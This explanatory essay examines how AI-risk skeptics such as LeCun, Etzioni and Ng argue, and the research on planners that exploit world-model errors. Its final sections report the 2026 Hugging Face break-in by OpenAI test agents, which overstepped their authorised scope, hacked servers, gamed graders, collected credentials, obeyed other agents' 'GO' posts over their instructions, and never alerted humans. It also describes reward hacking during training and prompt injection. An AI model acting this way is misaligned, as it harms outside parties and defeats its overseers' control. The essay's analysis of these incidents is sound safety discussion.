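In 2023, Byrnes accepted that LeCun's architecture might lead to controllable and kind machines. But he argued that someone would first have to work out exactly what code to put in the intrinsic cost, the fixed part that scores how bad a state is. He considered this a hard problem, and the 2022 paper covers it in a few phrases. He thought a machine built from the paper's hints would probably try to escape human control, deceiving people if necessary.

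Three of the drives in the paper already give a machine reasons to manipulate people or reduce their control over it. A machine that scores a low battery as bad, and predicts that its owners may not recharge it, has a reason to sweet-talk them or to find a power supply it can use without permission. A machine that avoids pain has a reason to limit people's ability to hurt it. A curious machine has a reason not to depend on people for new things to do.

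Byrnes doesn't think designers could solve this by removing hunger, pain and curiosity. The machine may need curiosity to learn at all, and a useful goal such as designing a better solar cell gives it similar reasons to seek control. He also rejects the argument that the machine would be a good colleague if treated well, as people with these drives can be. Most people also have built-in kindness. Sociopaths get just as hungry as anyone else, but good treatment doesn't make them kind.

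This part of the critique applies less to a machine that plans only a few seconds ahead, since it gains nothing by securing next year's electricity. But LeCun's design includes a critic that estimates later costs and higher levels that plan further ahead, such as for a whole journey. Removing the critic and these levels would make the machine safer but much less useful.

Empathy was one of the drives that might have balanced the others. The paper suggested that a machine could find people's joy pleasant and their pain unpleasant, but it didn't explain how to build this, so Byrnes sketched a method. People would watch video from the robot's cameras and score each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions, such as whether a nearby human is feeling joy, feeling pain or praising the robot. Engineers would train a network to predict a weighted average of the scores, then freeze it and put it in the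 intrinsic cost.

In Byrnes's example of what could go wrong, the machine straps people to beds and keeps them on heroin and morphine drips until they deliriously thank it for leaving the drips on. The network might give this a perfect score, because the machine has company and praise and nobody is in pain. Byrnes sees no strong reason to believe that the machine would avoid everything of this kind, though he does not say it would necessarily do this.

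The problem is that two learned parts must judge situations unlike those they learned from. The frozen network learned from ordinary video, and the critic learned from the machine's past costs. The machine's search then tends to find the cases they misjudge. For example, a machine that gets good scores from watching films of happy people might start editing films and discover that certain odd textures raise the score much further. Byrnes notes that this becomes much more worrying when somebody wants to switch the film off.

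Freezing the intrinsic cost may keep the machine from drifting, but it also preserves any mistakes until the designers replace it.

### Answers to Byrnes

LeCun does not seem to have replied to Byrnes, but several readers did in the comments. One pointed out that the intrinsic cost would receive the machine's abstract description of the world, not raw video. Byrnes agreed that this might lessen one of the two problems. But people would then have to label the machine's internal states, which are hard to interpret, and those states would keep changing as the machine learned while the frozen network stayed the same.

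Another reader took "immutable" to mean slow to change. He thought designers could carefully revise the guardrails between versions, as long as the world model changed slowly enough for the guardrails, and people's understanding of the machine, to keep up. The world model's higher levels, he thought, might have to stay much the same for five years at a time. This answer is coherent, but companies that release new models every few months are unlikely to accept it.

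A third reader suggested using a model trained on huge amounts of text and video to estimate how people would feel in a given situation. Byrnes said that some training of this kind was already standard and was not the hard part.

This suggestion looks better now than it did in 2023, because language models have become good at judging situations described to them, as GPT-4o did with Thorstad's question about tumours. LeCun's machine predicts the result of each plan before it acts, so engineers could turn those predictions into descriptions and have a second model judge them. LeCun's guardrails would then depend on the kind of model he considers unsafe. The judge would also make mistakes, and the planner's search would tend to find plans that it wrongly approves.

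Byrnes also objects to the order of the research. Although a position paper leaves every part sketchy, he compares this one to a proposal to engineer a new intelligent species that gives only a few sentences to whether the species will care about people. If the drives turn out to be harder to design than the rest, researchers could publish instructions for building capable machines before anyone knows how to make them care about people.

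LeCun's group has so far built the world model first, which is the order Byrnes warned against. A reasonable defence is that nobody can test a guardrail on a planner that doesn't exist yet. That defence has been weaker since 2025, when V-JEPA 2 began to plan the movements of real robot arms.

### Experiments with faulty world models

*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) measures how often a planner settles on a plan that looks good only because the world model is wrong. It tests two common search methods, CEM and MPPI, on publicly released world models. CEM samples many action sequences, keeps the best ones and samples again close to those. MPPI also samples many sequences, but averages them, giving more weight to the better ones.

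In three test conditions, 52%, 16% and 7% of the final plans exploited errors in the world model, and the models could not detect that these plans were bad. An obvious precaution is to clip the actions, or keep them within a set range, so that the planner can't propose bizarre movements. The V-JEPA 2 researchers did something similar with their robot arms. Clipping lowered the 52% to 37% and the 7% to 1%, but the 16% did not change.

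The paper also describes a case, from Boney and colleagues, in which the true result got worse as the planner kept revising its plan, while the predicted result stayed high. The machine therefore had no sign that more planning was making its behaviour worse. Developers of language models have a related problem when they train a model against a learned score of answer quality, because the model can learn to raise the score without giving better answers.

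*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) explains how such errors arise. World models are typically trained on recordings of experts, but a planner chooses whatever actions improve its score, even if no expert would do anything similar. These actions lead to states that are rare or absent in the training data, where the model's predictions are poor. Each prediction is also the starting point for the next, so small errors grow over a long plan. The paper's remedy is to collect the planner's action sequences, correct them to show what the actions really lead to, and train the world model further on the results.

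Another approach is to change the planner. Some planners improve a plan by calculating how the predicted result would change if a state or an action were slightly different. A learned model's predictions may change sharply in response to tiny, meaningless changes in a state, which can lead the planner to false plans. GRASP, the planner in *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (2026), ignores the effect of changing the model's input states and uses only the effect of changing the actions. This removes one source of false plans, but the model can still mispredict what an action will do.

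These experiments measure task completion, and no similar experiment on LeCun's guardrails is known, so the percentages don't carry over directly. Most plans that exploit an error are probably useless rather than dangerous, since a robot arm that misses a cup usually hurts nobody. A strict limit also puts no pressure on the planner to lower the predicted harm once a plan is within the limit. But C and G use the same predicted states, and a model that is wrong about where the cup will end up can also be wrong about where the toddler will be.

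### Testing, simple rules and weak systems

LeCun expects engineers to improve the guardrails by testing and correcting them, as they did with aeroplanes. Retraining a world model on the planner's mistakes is a small example of this method. The method depends on knowing what a plan would actually have led to, which is easy to find out when a robot is pushing blocks in a simulator, but much harder when a plan might injure someone or ruin a business.

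Testing also works only if it reveals the serious faults and the machine lets people correct them. The guardrail of submission to humans is supposed to ensure that the machine allows correction, so that guardrail has to work before engineers can count on repairing the other guardrails. A machine with a faulty rule about knives is dangerous, but people can fix the rule if the machine accepts the change.

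Simple rules are LeCun's best answer to the problem of definition, because a rule about knives doesn't require a theory of human values. Several rules can also back one another up. If three guardrails each miss a certain danger 10% of the time, and their failures are independent, all three will miss it once in a thousand times. But if the misses all happen because a shared world model fails to predict that someone will step through a door, the guardrails will fail together and the chance will still be 10%. Separate sensors and separately trained models would make the failures more independent but the machine more expensive.

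Simple rules also work better for physical tasks, such as kitchen work, than for office work. A designer can express "don't run people over" in distances and speeds, but has no comparable way to measure whether a contract is misleading.

LeCun's remaining reply is that engineers will be able to start with weak machines. At an event in Seoul in October 2026, he pointed out that robots still struggle with household tasks that a ten-year-old can do without training (Jo, 2026, *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI's shift to physical world*). He also argued there that AI develops gradually in many fields, so a machine with superhuman powers cannot suddenly appear and take over (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*).

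Gradual progress would help only if it were slow enough for people to find and fix the faults in one generation of machines before building the next. The time horizons that METR measures are doubling several times a year. This is gradual in that there is no single leap, but it leaves little time for repairs.

The faults of weak machines would also have to resemble those of strong ones. In the earlier calculation, a planner that considers 100 harmful plans gets one past the guardrail about 10% of the time, while one that considers 10,000 almost always does. The guardrail and the world model are the same in both cases, so a faster computer alone could make a machine fail tests it had passed. Testers could partly compensate by giving the planner far more search time in the laboratory than it will ever have in use.

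Engineers can also make a planner avoid actions whose results it can't predict well. Some researchers train several world models and check whether they agree, and others penalize plans with uncertain outcomes. Byrnes sees some promise in keeping a machine close to familiar situations, but he warns that the obvious ways to do this would also cripple its ability to learn and invent.

LeCun agrees that machines should be able to predict how reliable their predictions are, but he wants them to use this ability to learn. In his conversation with Manyika, he said that when the outcome of an action is uncertain, the system should take the action and learn from the result, as babies do when they throw toys from a high chair to see whether they fall. This is reasonable in a laboratory but not near a toddler, so the machine needs some way to switch between exploring and being cautious. In LeCun's design,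 the configurator would do this, but he has explained it less than any other part.

### Did LeCun concede the danger?

When LeCun says that AI needs guardrails, he is in one sense admitting that goal-pursuing AI is dangerous by default. A planner with a task cost and no guardrails would carry hot coffee past the toddler whenever that was quicker. This is consistent with what he said before. His slides from January 2017 already included a fixed safeguard, and in 2019 he told Russell that leaving out such terms would be like building a car without brakes, which makes sense only if he thought the machine would be dangerous without them. But he denied that competent people would leave them out or find them hard to design.

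His guardrails are therefore a more detailed version of his 2019 position on agency. Built-in submission is also consistent with his claim that intelligence brings no wish to dominate, since that claim was about drives that nobody had put there. Still, it is odd to insist on submission if machines have no tendency to resist people. He may mean only that they should follow orders, or he may take instrumental goals more seriously than his remarks about "a fantasy world" suggested.

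LeCun now describes the work as harder than he did in 2019, when he said that simple terms in the objective would "easily" prevent the behaviour Russell feared. In Seoul, he acknowledged that getting objective-driven systems to check safety constraints before they act is not a simple technical task, though he still believed that engineers could manage it, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆* (2026). The two remarks do not strictly conflict, because the first was about writing the safety terms and the second was about building a machine that can apply them. But "easily" now looks like an overstatement, because safety terms protect nobody until a machine can apply them.

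Two of LeCun's claims about the finished machine are in more serious tension. He says its reasoning will guarantee that it respects the guardrails, but he also compares AI safety to aircraft safety. Aircraft are very safe, but nobody guarantees that they won't crash. Engineers made them safe by investigating accidents and correcting designs, and they can say how often various parts fail. The evidence about planners and world models doesn't support the guarantee. The aircraft comparison is more modest and could turn out to be right, but nobody has yet measured how often LeCun's guardrails would fail.

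## Which other skeptics took up agents, and does commercial interest explain it?

Oren Etzioni worked on fixed safety rules for software agents more than twenty years before LeCun outlined his guardrails. He later became a prominent critic of takeover fears, and ten years after that he helped start a company that sold an agent. He had a stake in that company for only a small part of this time, so his career is a useful test of the suspicion that skeptics say whatever suits their business.

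### Rules for a softbot

*The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) is named after Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. Daniel Weld and Etzioni were computer scientists at the University of Washington, where Etzioni built software robots called "softbots". They warned that society would reject autonomous agents "unless we have some credible means of making them safe".

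In one of their examples, a user orders a softbot to bring disk use below 90%, and it does so by deleting irreplaceable files. In another, a robot fills a pothole but leaves a steamroller and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway. Like Russell's coffee robot, neither machine chose its own goal.

Weld and Etzioni proposed two kinds of rule, called dont-disturb and restore. Each applies to some condition C:

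- A plan obeys dont-disturb(C) if everything that satisfies C at the start still satisfies it after every step.
- A plan obeys restore(C) if everything that satisfies C at the start satisfies it again after the last step, unless the user's goal requires otherwise.

To protect files, C could be "this item is on a backup tape or still exists as a file". Deleting a file that is also on tape leaves C true, but the rule forbids deleting the only copy because that makes C false.

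Before adding an action to its plan, the planner compares each of the action's effects with each rule. Suppose the action is to delete the only copy of someone's article. The planner checks whether the harm has already happened, in which case the action would make nothing worse, but here the article still exists. It also checks whether the harm depends on a condition it can prevent. A copying command, for example, overwrites an old file only if the names match, but deletion has no such condition. The planner can still make the deletion harmless by copying the article to tape first. Otherwise the softbot must find another way to free up space or refuse the order.

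A restore rule is weaker. It lets a softbot unpack compressed mail files to look for a message, as long as it packs them up again afterwards. If the softbot can't both carry out the order and restore what it changed, it carries out the order.

The dont-disturb rules can never conflict, because an agent that does nothing satisfies all of them. For the same reason, they don't cover the second half of Asimov's law, about harm through inaction. Weld and Etzioni considered extending them to make an agent stop people from harming themselves, but guessed that users would find this "extremely annoying".

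Dont-disturb is a strict limit, in the sense used for LeCun's guardrail objectives, so the planner cannot delete the article no matter how much time that would save. The 1994 planner also accepts any plan that reaches the goal within the rules, while LeCun's planner searches for the plan with the best score. The 1994 planner therefore has less opportunity to find a plan that looks good only because of an error.

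The method works in theory because Weld and Etzioni assumed a very simple world. The agent knows everything about the starting state, only the agent changes the world, and every action has predictable effects that engineers have listed in advance. Weld and Etzioni acknowledged these simplifications and called their paper a "call to arms" rather than a solution.

A modern language model has no such list. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) calls the idea of programming unbreakable rules into the most advanced AI science fiction, because developers "grow" these systems by something like trial and error. This is a fair objection to rules inside the model, but it doesn't apply to ordinary software outside the model, which can still block a deletion command from the model.

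### The calculator

In December 2014, Etzioni was running the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen had set up that year. Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking had been warning about AI, and Etzioni answered them in an essay, "AI Won't Exterminate Us — it Will Empower Us". The University of Washington's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* includes passages from it. Etzioni wrote that the dystopian view was wrong "for one simple reason", that it "equates intelligence with autonomy". Expecting AI to start doing what it wants for its own purposes was, he wrote, "like saying a calculator will start making its own calculations".

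He also claimed that programs of the time could not read elementary school textbooks or pass fourth-grade science tests, and that much of what an average child finds easy would remain extremely difficult for AI "for many years to come".

The essay drew some sharp replies on the forum LessWrong, in a thread opened by SeekingEternity (*Etzioni*, 2014). A commenter called Kawoomba said that a general problem-solver used as a tool was only one program loop away from being an agent. Another, Luke_A_Somers, argued that the final goals people give an AI are enough for it to do harm, even if it never invents its own. A third, chaosmage, was more sympathetic to Etzioni. He agreed that the tool and agent modes were close, but thought that anyone who believed general intelligence and autonomy were inseparable needed to show it much more rigorously.

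Kawoomba's remark about the loop has held up well. Ng's agentic workflows put a program loop around a model that only produces text, although the loop alone doesn't produce the agent Kawoomba feared, one that wants to exterminate people. Luke_A_Somers made the more damaging objection, which Etzioni should have anticipated because his own softbot had deleted the files without any will of its own.

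### All AI, or the AI of the day?

Etzioni's other statements don't support reading the essay as a promise that AI will never act on its own, though people can easily remember it that way.

Scientific American asked him about the warnings from Hawking, Musk and Bill Gates in a 2016 interview, *AI Is Not out to Get Us*. He said it was "absolutely" possible for AI to doom the human race over a thousand years or the indefinite future. But he put existential risks "decades away if not centuries away", and did not want them to distract from concerns about jobs and weapons. He had asked fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence when a computer would be as smart as people in the broad sense. None expected it within ten years, two-thirds thought it would take 25 years or more, and a quarter said never.

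Etzioni also used the survey in an article against Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* relied partly on other surveys. *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, a reply published soon after in MIT Technology Review, complained that Etzioni had not addressed the explanation that made the book influential. The complaint is reasonable, because a poll about dates can't show whether a goal-directed machine would resist being switched off.

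Etzioni explained his distinction most fully in a lecture at the Stevens Institute of Technology, *Is Artificial Intelligence Good or Evil?* (Etzioni, 2017). He drew a two-by-two table with intelligence on one axis and autonomy on the other. He classed teenagers drinking on a Saturday night as high in autonomy and low in intelligence. He classed the Go program AlphaGo as high in intelligence and low in autonomy, because it could choose its next move but "can't even decide on its own to play another game".

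He then used the table to explain where danger comes from. Computer viruses aren't intelligent, but they can do enormous damage because they copy themselves from machine to machine. Of weapons that decide whom to kill, he said, "The intelligence is not the problem. It's the autonomy." He wanted every AI system to have an "impregnable" off switch. He repeated the demand the following February in *Written Testimony of Oren Etzioni* (Etzioni, 2018), where he also told a congressional subcommittee that "we are building narrow systems".

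He was therefore making two claims. The first, about all AI, is that intelligence does not bring autonomy with it. This is the narrow form of the no-drives claim, and Bostrom accepts something very similar. The second is that AI in 2014 had hardly any autonomy, which was true but could change as soon as somebody built a different kind of system.

Etzioni also used "autonomy" differently in the essay and the lecture. In the essay it meant having purposes of one's own. In the lecture he called a virus dangerous because of its autonomy, though a virus has no more purposes of its own than a calculator does. If acting without a person in control is enough to make a program dangerous, then its lack of a will is much less reassuring than the essay suggested.

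In 2020, Etzioni proposed a way to tell when the timing claim no longer held. His article in MIT Technology Review, summarised in the forum post *New article from Oren Etzioni*, listed "canaries", or signs that people should start to worry. These were machines that could formulate learning problems for themselves, cars that could fully drive themselves, AI that could work as a doctor, and programs that could pass limited versions of the Turing test, such as puzzles about what a pronoun refers to.

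Language models now solve the pronoun puzzles, and driverless taxis carry passengers in several American cities, though not everywhere a person could drive. By Etzioni's own list, some of his reassurance no longer holds. The post suggested one reason not to panic: anyone who had put self-driving cars and AI doctors into practical use would already have solved limited versions of the safety problem. But warning signs are useful only if they appear long enough before the danger, and Etzioni's list can't guarantee that.

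### Vercept

Etzioni co-founded Vercept in late 2024 with several former researchers from the Allen Institute. Its agent, Vy, took instructions in plain language or learned from a demonstration. According to GeekWire, it could enter data, produce videos or organise files. The softbot had gone wrong on this sort of job in 1994.

Software usually connects to other software through a programming interface, which offers a fixed set of functions. Vy instead found the buttons and text on the screen and operated them as a person would. The Decoder reported that Vercept's model scored 92% on a test of finding the right item on a screen, compared with 18.3% for an OpenAI model, but that the gap was only about seven points on a newer version of the test.

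This approach makes an agent more useful, because it can work with almost any program, but also harder to restrict. A programming interface may have no delete function, but an agent that uses the screen can press any button its user can. The agent must also predict what each button will do, whereas the 1994 planner could look up the effects in a list.

Vercept's investors included Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Jeff Dean, the chief scientist of Google DeepMind. A funding round of $16 million in January 2025 valued the company at $67 million. Its chief executive, Kiana Ehsani, later said it had raised more than $50 million in all. Anthropic bought Vercept in February 2026 for an undisclosed price and arranged to shut Vy down within 30 days.

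Three of Vercept's founders went to Anthropic, but Etzioni did not. He told GeekWire he was pleased with a "positive return" but disappointed that a company with so much traction was "basically throwing in the towel". He partly blamed a failure to hire business staff, according to Dataconomy, and argued publicly with Vercept's lead investor about the sale. None of his reported objections concerned the danger of agents.

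Etzioni's 2014 essay denied that AI would start pursuing purposes of its own. Vy pursued its user's purposes, so it did not contradict the essay. It would have contradicted a claim that software would never act without a person choosing each step, but Etzioni could hardly have believed that, because he had spent the early 1990s trying to build software that did.

The calculator comparison still fits Vy poorly, because Vy worked out which operations to perform, whereas a calculator's user selects them. The 2017 table is more awkward for him, because Vercept was moving machines towards the corner with high intelligence and high autonomy, and he had told his audience that the danger lay in autonomy. He had called for off switches and careful thought rather than a ban, so his work at Vercept was in tension with his earlier position but did not reverse it.

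### "Power tools, but still tools"

Shortly before the sale, Etzioni talked about agents at an event near Seattle that GeekWire covered. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, had described the technology as the birth of a new digital species. Etzioni disagreed. "These are still tools," he said. "Power tools, but still tools working on our behalf."

He did not oversell them. An agent might save him an hour and a half on one request and produce garbage on a nearly identical one, and he thought "artificial reliability" was still some way off. He called Moltbook, a social network for bots that had attracted 1.6 million agents in a weekend, a "security nightmare". The agents ran on people's own machines and had access to private information, but they read posts that anyone could have written. An attacker could hide instructions in a post, and an agent might follow them, an attack known as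 prompt injection. He also worried that thousands of agents might flood local and congressional elections with fake media.

Etzioni has since written about agents in a regular column, *Etzioni on AI*. In August, Etzioni (2026) proposed a dont-disturb rule for the general public, advising people to decide once what AI may never do on their behalf. Another column that year, "Murphy's Law of AI", discussed a series of AI break-ins that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had disclosed within three weeks. Etzioni called the break-ins entirely predictable and argued that better alignment would not prevent the next one. He wanted people to limit what an agent can touch.

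He made the same recommendation in a debate with Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who has long warned about AI takeover. Etzioni said in October that they disagreed about whether OpenAI's breakout that summer was rogue AI or human error, but agreed that AI systems should have only the access they need.

Etzioni's advice to restrict access is more cautious than his power saw metaphor. Restricting access makes sense for something that may take unexpected steps towards its goal, whether or not it has a will, and a power saw, though dangerous, doesn't do that. His current position is close to the one he took with Weld in 1994 and fits the design claim. His 2014 essay, with its calculator comparison, differs from both.

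### Who gains from reassurance?

All three men have had money or a business at stake in the systems they promote.

| | Stake in agents | What would help the business | Was dismissing takeover fears by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ng | Courses on building agents; AI Fund, which starts companies that use them | Developers and firms adopting agents without much fear or regulation | Early 2015 |
| LeCun | AMI Labs, the start-up he chairs | Investors believing that language models are a dead end and that world models are useful and safe | 2015 |
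| Etzioni | Vercept, until its sale; also a start-up incubator that backed it, and the venture firm Madrona | Customers trusting an agent with their computers | 2014 |

Ng, LeCun and Etzioni each dismissed fears of an AI takeover years before today's kind of agents were on sale, so a wish to sell agents can't explain why they first did so. But Ng and LeCun were already working for Baidu and Facebook, which had reasons to want the public relaxed about AI in general. Etzioni was at a non-profit institute, though its purpose was to develop AI.

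Commercial interest better explains what these skeptics chose to emphasise later. Ng teaches people to build agents, so he has good reason to talk about what agents can do and little reason to revisit an old estimate of centuries. LeCun's company benefits when he says that language models are unsafe and his own design is safe, but he sketched a planner with fixed safeguards in 2017, long before he had a company to build it.

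Commercial interest in agents doesn't separate the skeptics from the people they criticise. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the 2023 statement about the risk of extinction from AI, and their companies sell agents too. Money can explain why so many people build agents, but not why only some of them are frightened of AI.

### Who gains from fear?

Ng made the opposite accusation in 2023, arguing that companies, charities and individuals profit from fear of AI. This is plausible, since a large company may benefit from strict rules that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow. A charity can raise money to fight the danger, and someone who predicts catastrophe is likely to get more invitations to speak.

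Others have since taken up the argument. After an OpenAI test model broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Klonick (2026) wrote in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that self-serving hype was steering regulators towards the wrong fixes.

Ng was right that these incentives exist, but they don't show that the fears are mistaken. Companies that sell smoke alarms profit from the fear of fire, which is a real danger. Some people accuse Ng of playing down risks to sell courses, but a financial motive wouldn't show that he is wrong either. Airlines profit from the accurate belief that flying is safe.

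A person's motive affects how far anyone should rely on their word. Suppose an expert with no stake would call agents safe 90% of the time if they were safe and 30% of the time if they weren't. A listener who was 50% confident that agents are safe should become 75% confident after hearing this expert call them safe. Now suppose an expert who sells agents would call them safe 95% of the time if they were and 85% of the time if they weren't. Hearing this expert call them safe should raise the same listener's confidence only to about 53%. The seller's opinion is very weak evidence that agents are safe, but it isn't evidence that they are dangerous. The same reasoning applies to warnings from a campaigner whose income depends on alarm.

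By the same reasoning, a statement against the speaker's interest deserves extra weight. Etzioni complained about unreliable agents while he was still part of Vercept, which sold one. This is only a modest example, because Vercept could present itself as the reliable alternative. It can be hard to tell whether a statement serves an AI company's interest. A report that a model escaped from a test may scare customers away, or it may attract them by showing how powerful the model is.

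When an argument is open to inspection, readers don't need to take anyone's word for it. The validity of Russell's calculation about the off switch doesn't depend on who, if anyone, paid him to write it. Similarly, whether a revision loop improves code doesn't depend on what Ng earns from teaching people to build one.

### What customers want

Motive matters more directly for the builders' forecast, because that forecast is about what people have reason to do. Its strong form, that developers will not build autonomous, goal-pursuing AI, has proved false. Vercept competed with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Microsoft, as well as the free agent OpenClaw, whose creator OpenAI hired.

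The companies have invested billions and are under pressure to show returns, according to Scientific American's *AI Agents with More Autonomy Than Chatbots Are Coming*. But customers want agents too, and Etzioni's irritation with ChatGPT explains that demand better than any theory about the character of AI developers. He has described getting tired of switching between windows to follow its step-by-step instructions. When he finally asked it, "Do you work for me, or do I work for you?", it told him it couldn't do the work itself.

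The weaker forecast, that developers won't build such systems without safeguards, depends on whether customers will accept the safeguards. If an agent makes a mistake in one task out of a thousand, and each mistake costs its user $200, the average loss is 20 cents per task. If checking each task takes a minute of an employee's time at $30 an hour, the check costs 50 cents, so a sensible customer will turn it off. If each mistake cost $2,000, the average loss would be $2 per task and the same customer would keep the check.

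So the market can be expected to produce safeguards against mistakes that are common or expensive for the customer, such as deleted files. It does much less about harm to other people, of which an AI takeover would be the extreme case. If one task in a billion caused $10 billion of damage to strangers, the average damage would be $10 per task, far more than the cost of checking, but none of it would appear in the customer's accounts.

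Justin Cappos, a professor at New York University, said after the Hugging Face break-in that competitive pressure gives companies little incentive to impose safety controls unilaterally. He called this "the fundamental dilemma", according to NYU's *What Went Wrong*. A company that adds approval steps bears the whole burden and may lose customers to a rival that leaves them out.

In 1994, Weld and Etzioni hoped that customers would restrain developers, since society would reject agents that nobody could make safe. The rush to Moltbook suggests that many people will accept an agent long before anyone can vouch for its safety, though businesses with more to lose may be more careful. Etzioni no longer seems to expect restraint from the industry. In October, he and Tegmark also agreed that corporate self-regulation won't work.

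## How have Ng and LeCun answered the rogue-agent incidents of 2026?

Etzioni took the break-ins of summer 2026 as a reason to limit what agents can reach. Ng and LeCun also want better containment, but neither sees the incidents as a reason to fear AI itself. The break-in at Hugging Face, by agents that OpenAI was testing, has the fullest public record, so it is the best case against which to test Ng's and LeCun's replies.

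### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI wanted to measure how well its models could hack. Its test, ExploitGym, gives an agent software with a known weakness, which the agent must use to retrieve a secret code, called a flag, that proves it got in. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and OpenAI did not intend it to reach the open internet or the other agents. The company left off some of the safeguards in its public products to see the most the models could do.

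Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed. On 8 July, a stuck agent left a request for help inside an internal service that supplied software packages. Other agents found the request and replied, and the service became a message board.

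METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

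On 10 July, an agent found some Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the internet and shared them on the board. Over the next three days, agents ran their own commands on 41 of the company's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to the technical report OpenAI published in August.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, attributed it to an autonomous agent system whose underlying model the company could not identify. The company had found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. Its analysts later counted about 17,600 actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder. The Decoder also reports that Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI when OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, a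 week after the break-in ended.

Most of the agents had already obtained their flags by cheating. But some had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that the grader would also check how they got the flag. They tried to find out at Hugging Face how the grader worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the grader had no such check, so the agents could have handed in their flags days earlier and passed.

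### What the agents wrote before they went on

These models write out their reasoning as they work, so it is possible to see what they considered. They were instructed to use only the intended weakness and warned that any other approach would fail. One agent wrote that the user "only authorizes target server". Another noted that attacking outside systems went beyond the intended scope, then added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A third held back because its instructions did not cover Hugging Face, until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline and it took the post as authorisation.

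Some agents refused. One described the others' conduct as "clearly unethical" and stayed out. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this social engineering, although METR thinks that agent probably took part in the hacking. But of 533 agents that were on the board before the attack began, more than 90% soon joined in. Only three to six agents in all the transcripts considered alerting a human, and none did.

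METR's percentages are rougher than they look. Its researchers couldn't read so many long transcripts, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, do most of the work. The researchers warn that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about and may have described the agents too charitably.

OpenAI reports that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group. METR had an AI model sort the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and the model classified 66 of them as broadly interested in shared infrastructure or credentials. Omohundro and Bostrom had predicted something like this in their arguments about instrumental goals, since resources help with almost any goal.

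But the agents showed little sign of an urge to survive. Several volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their chance of passing, or to crash them permanently, because the results would help the others. This counts against the view that a capable machine will protect itself above all, and it fits the no-drives claim quite well. But that claim offers little reassurance, because the agents broke into another company without any such drive.

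### What OpenAI and Hugging Face found

OpenAI identified four patterns in the models' behaviour: cheating to get a better score, persisting with tasks that looked impossible, communicating through unauthorised channels, and adopting goals from one another.

Training had encouraged the cheating. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a high reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. In another, an agent had to publish a post that showed a particular time, but the website gave it no way to set the time. It took control of the computer it was running on and changed the time, and training rewarded that too. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model.

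OpenAI also missed several warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an earlier message board. On 27 June, staff traced an alert to an ExploitGym run and advised that stopping it was unnecessary. Heavy agent activity knocked out the software service on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which wiped the board. It resumed testing on 7 July, before the people in charge of the response understood what the board meant, and the agents had a new board the next day.

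OpenAI has monitors that read a model's reasoning and flag misconduct, but it was not running them on these tests. It says the current version of the monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

Hugging Face found that the agents had entered through weaknesses in how it processed user-uploaded datasets, and it has since fixed those weaknesses. The agents had moved through its systems over a weekend, so the company changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

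### Ng's laptop and hammer

Ng replied to the alarm in *Who's Responsible for Irresponsible AI?*, a letter published in The Batch on 18 September 2026. He thought hype had frightened people and that AI had not taken an unexpected, dangerous turn. In his view, the risk of human extinction had not increased over the previous few months. He considered the models' growing skill at hacking the biggest change and took it seriously, but did not think it would end the world.

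Ng first addressed the reports in some publications that 1,200 agents carried out the attack, remarking that his laptop was running about 1,300 processes as he wrote. He accepted the figure as "technically accurate", but METR counted about 700 agents in the attack itself.

Ng is right that a large number of programs running at once isn't uncanny. But unlike the processes on his laptop, the agents recruited one another for a project that nobody assigned, and this matters more than how many there were. Suppose each agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a way into some system. If 1,200 agents work separately, there is about a 70% chance that at least one gets in, and on average only about one does. If the first to succeed tells the others how, they can all get in. On 11 July, one agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers, another confirmed it on the board, and hundreds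 stopped what they were doing to join them.

Ng acknowledges that agents are "relentless" and can patiently combine weaknesses that people would take too long to combine. He expects defenders to have the advantage in the long run because they know more about their own systems and can fix the faults they find. Hugging Face's experience partly supports him. AI helped it detect the intrusion and then analyse the attackers' actions in hours instead of days. But guardrails on the commercial models it tried first blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it had to use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

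He also pointed out that people can already get leading open-weight models with the guardrails removed, and the world has not ended. That is good evidence about the models people could download in September, but OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to match the abilities of its test models soon.

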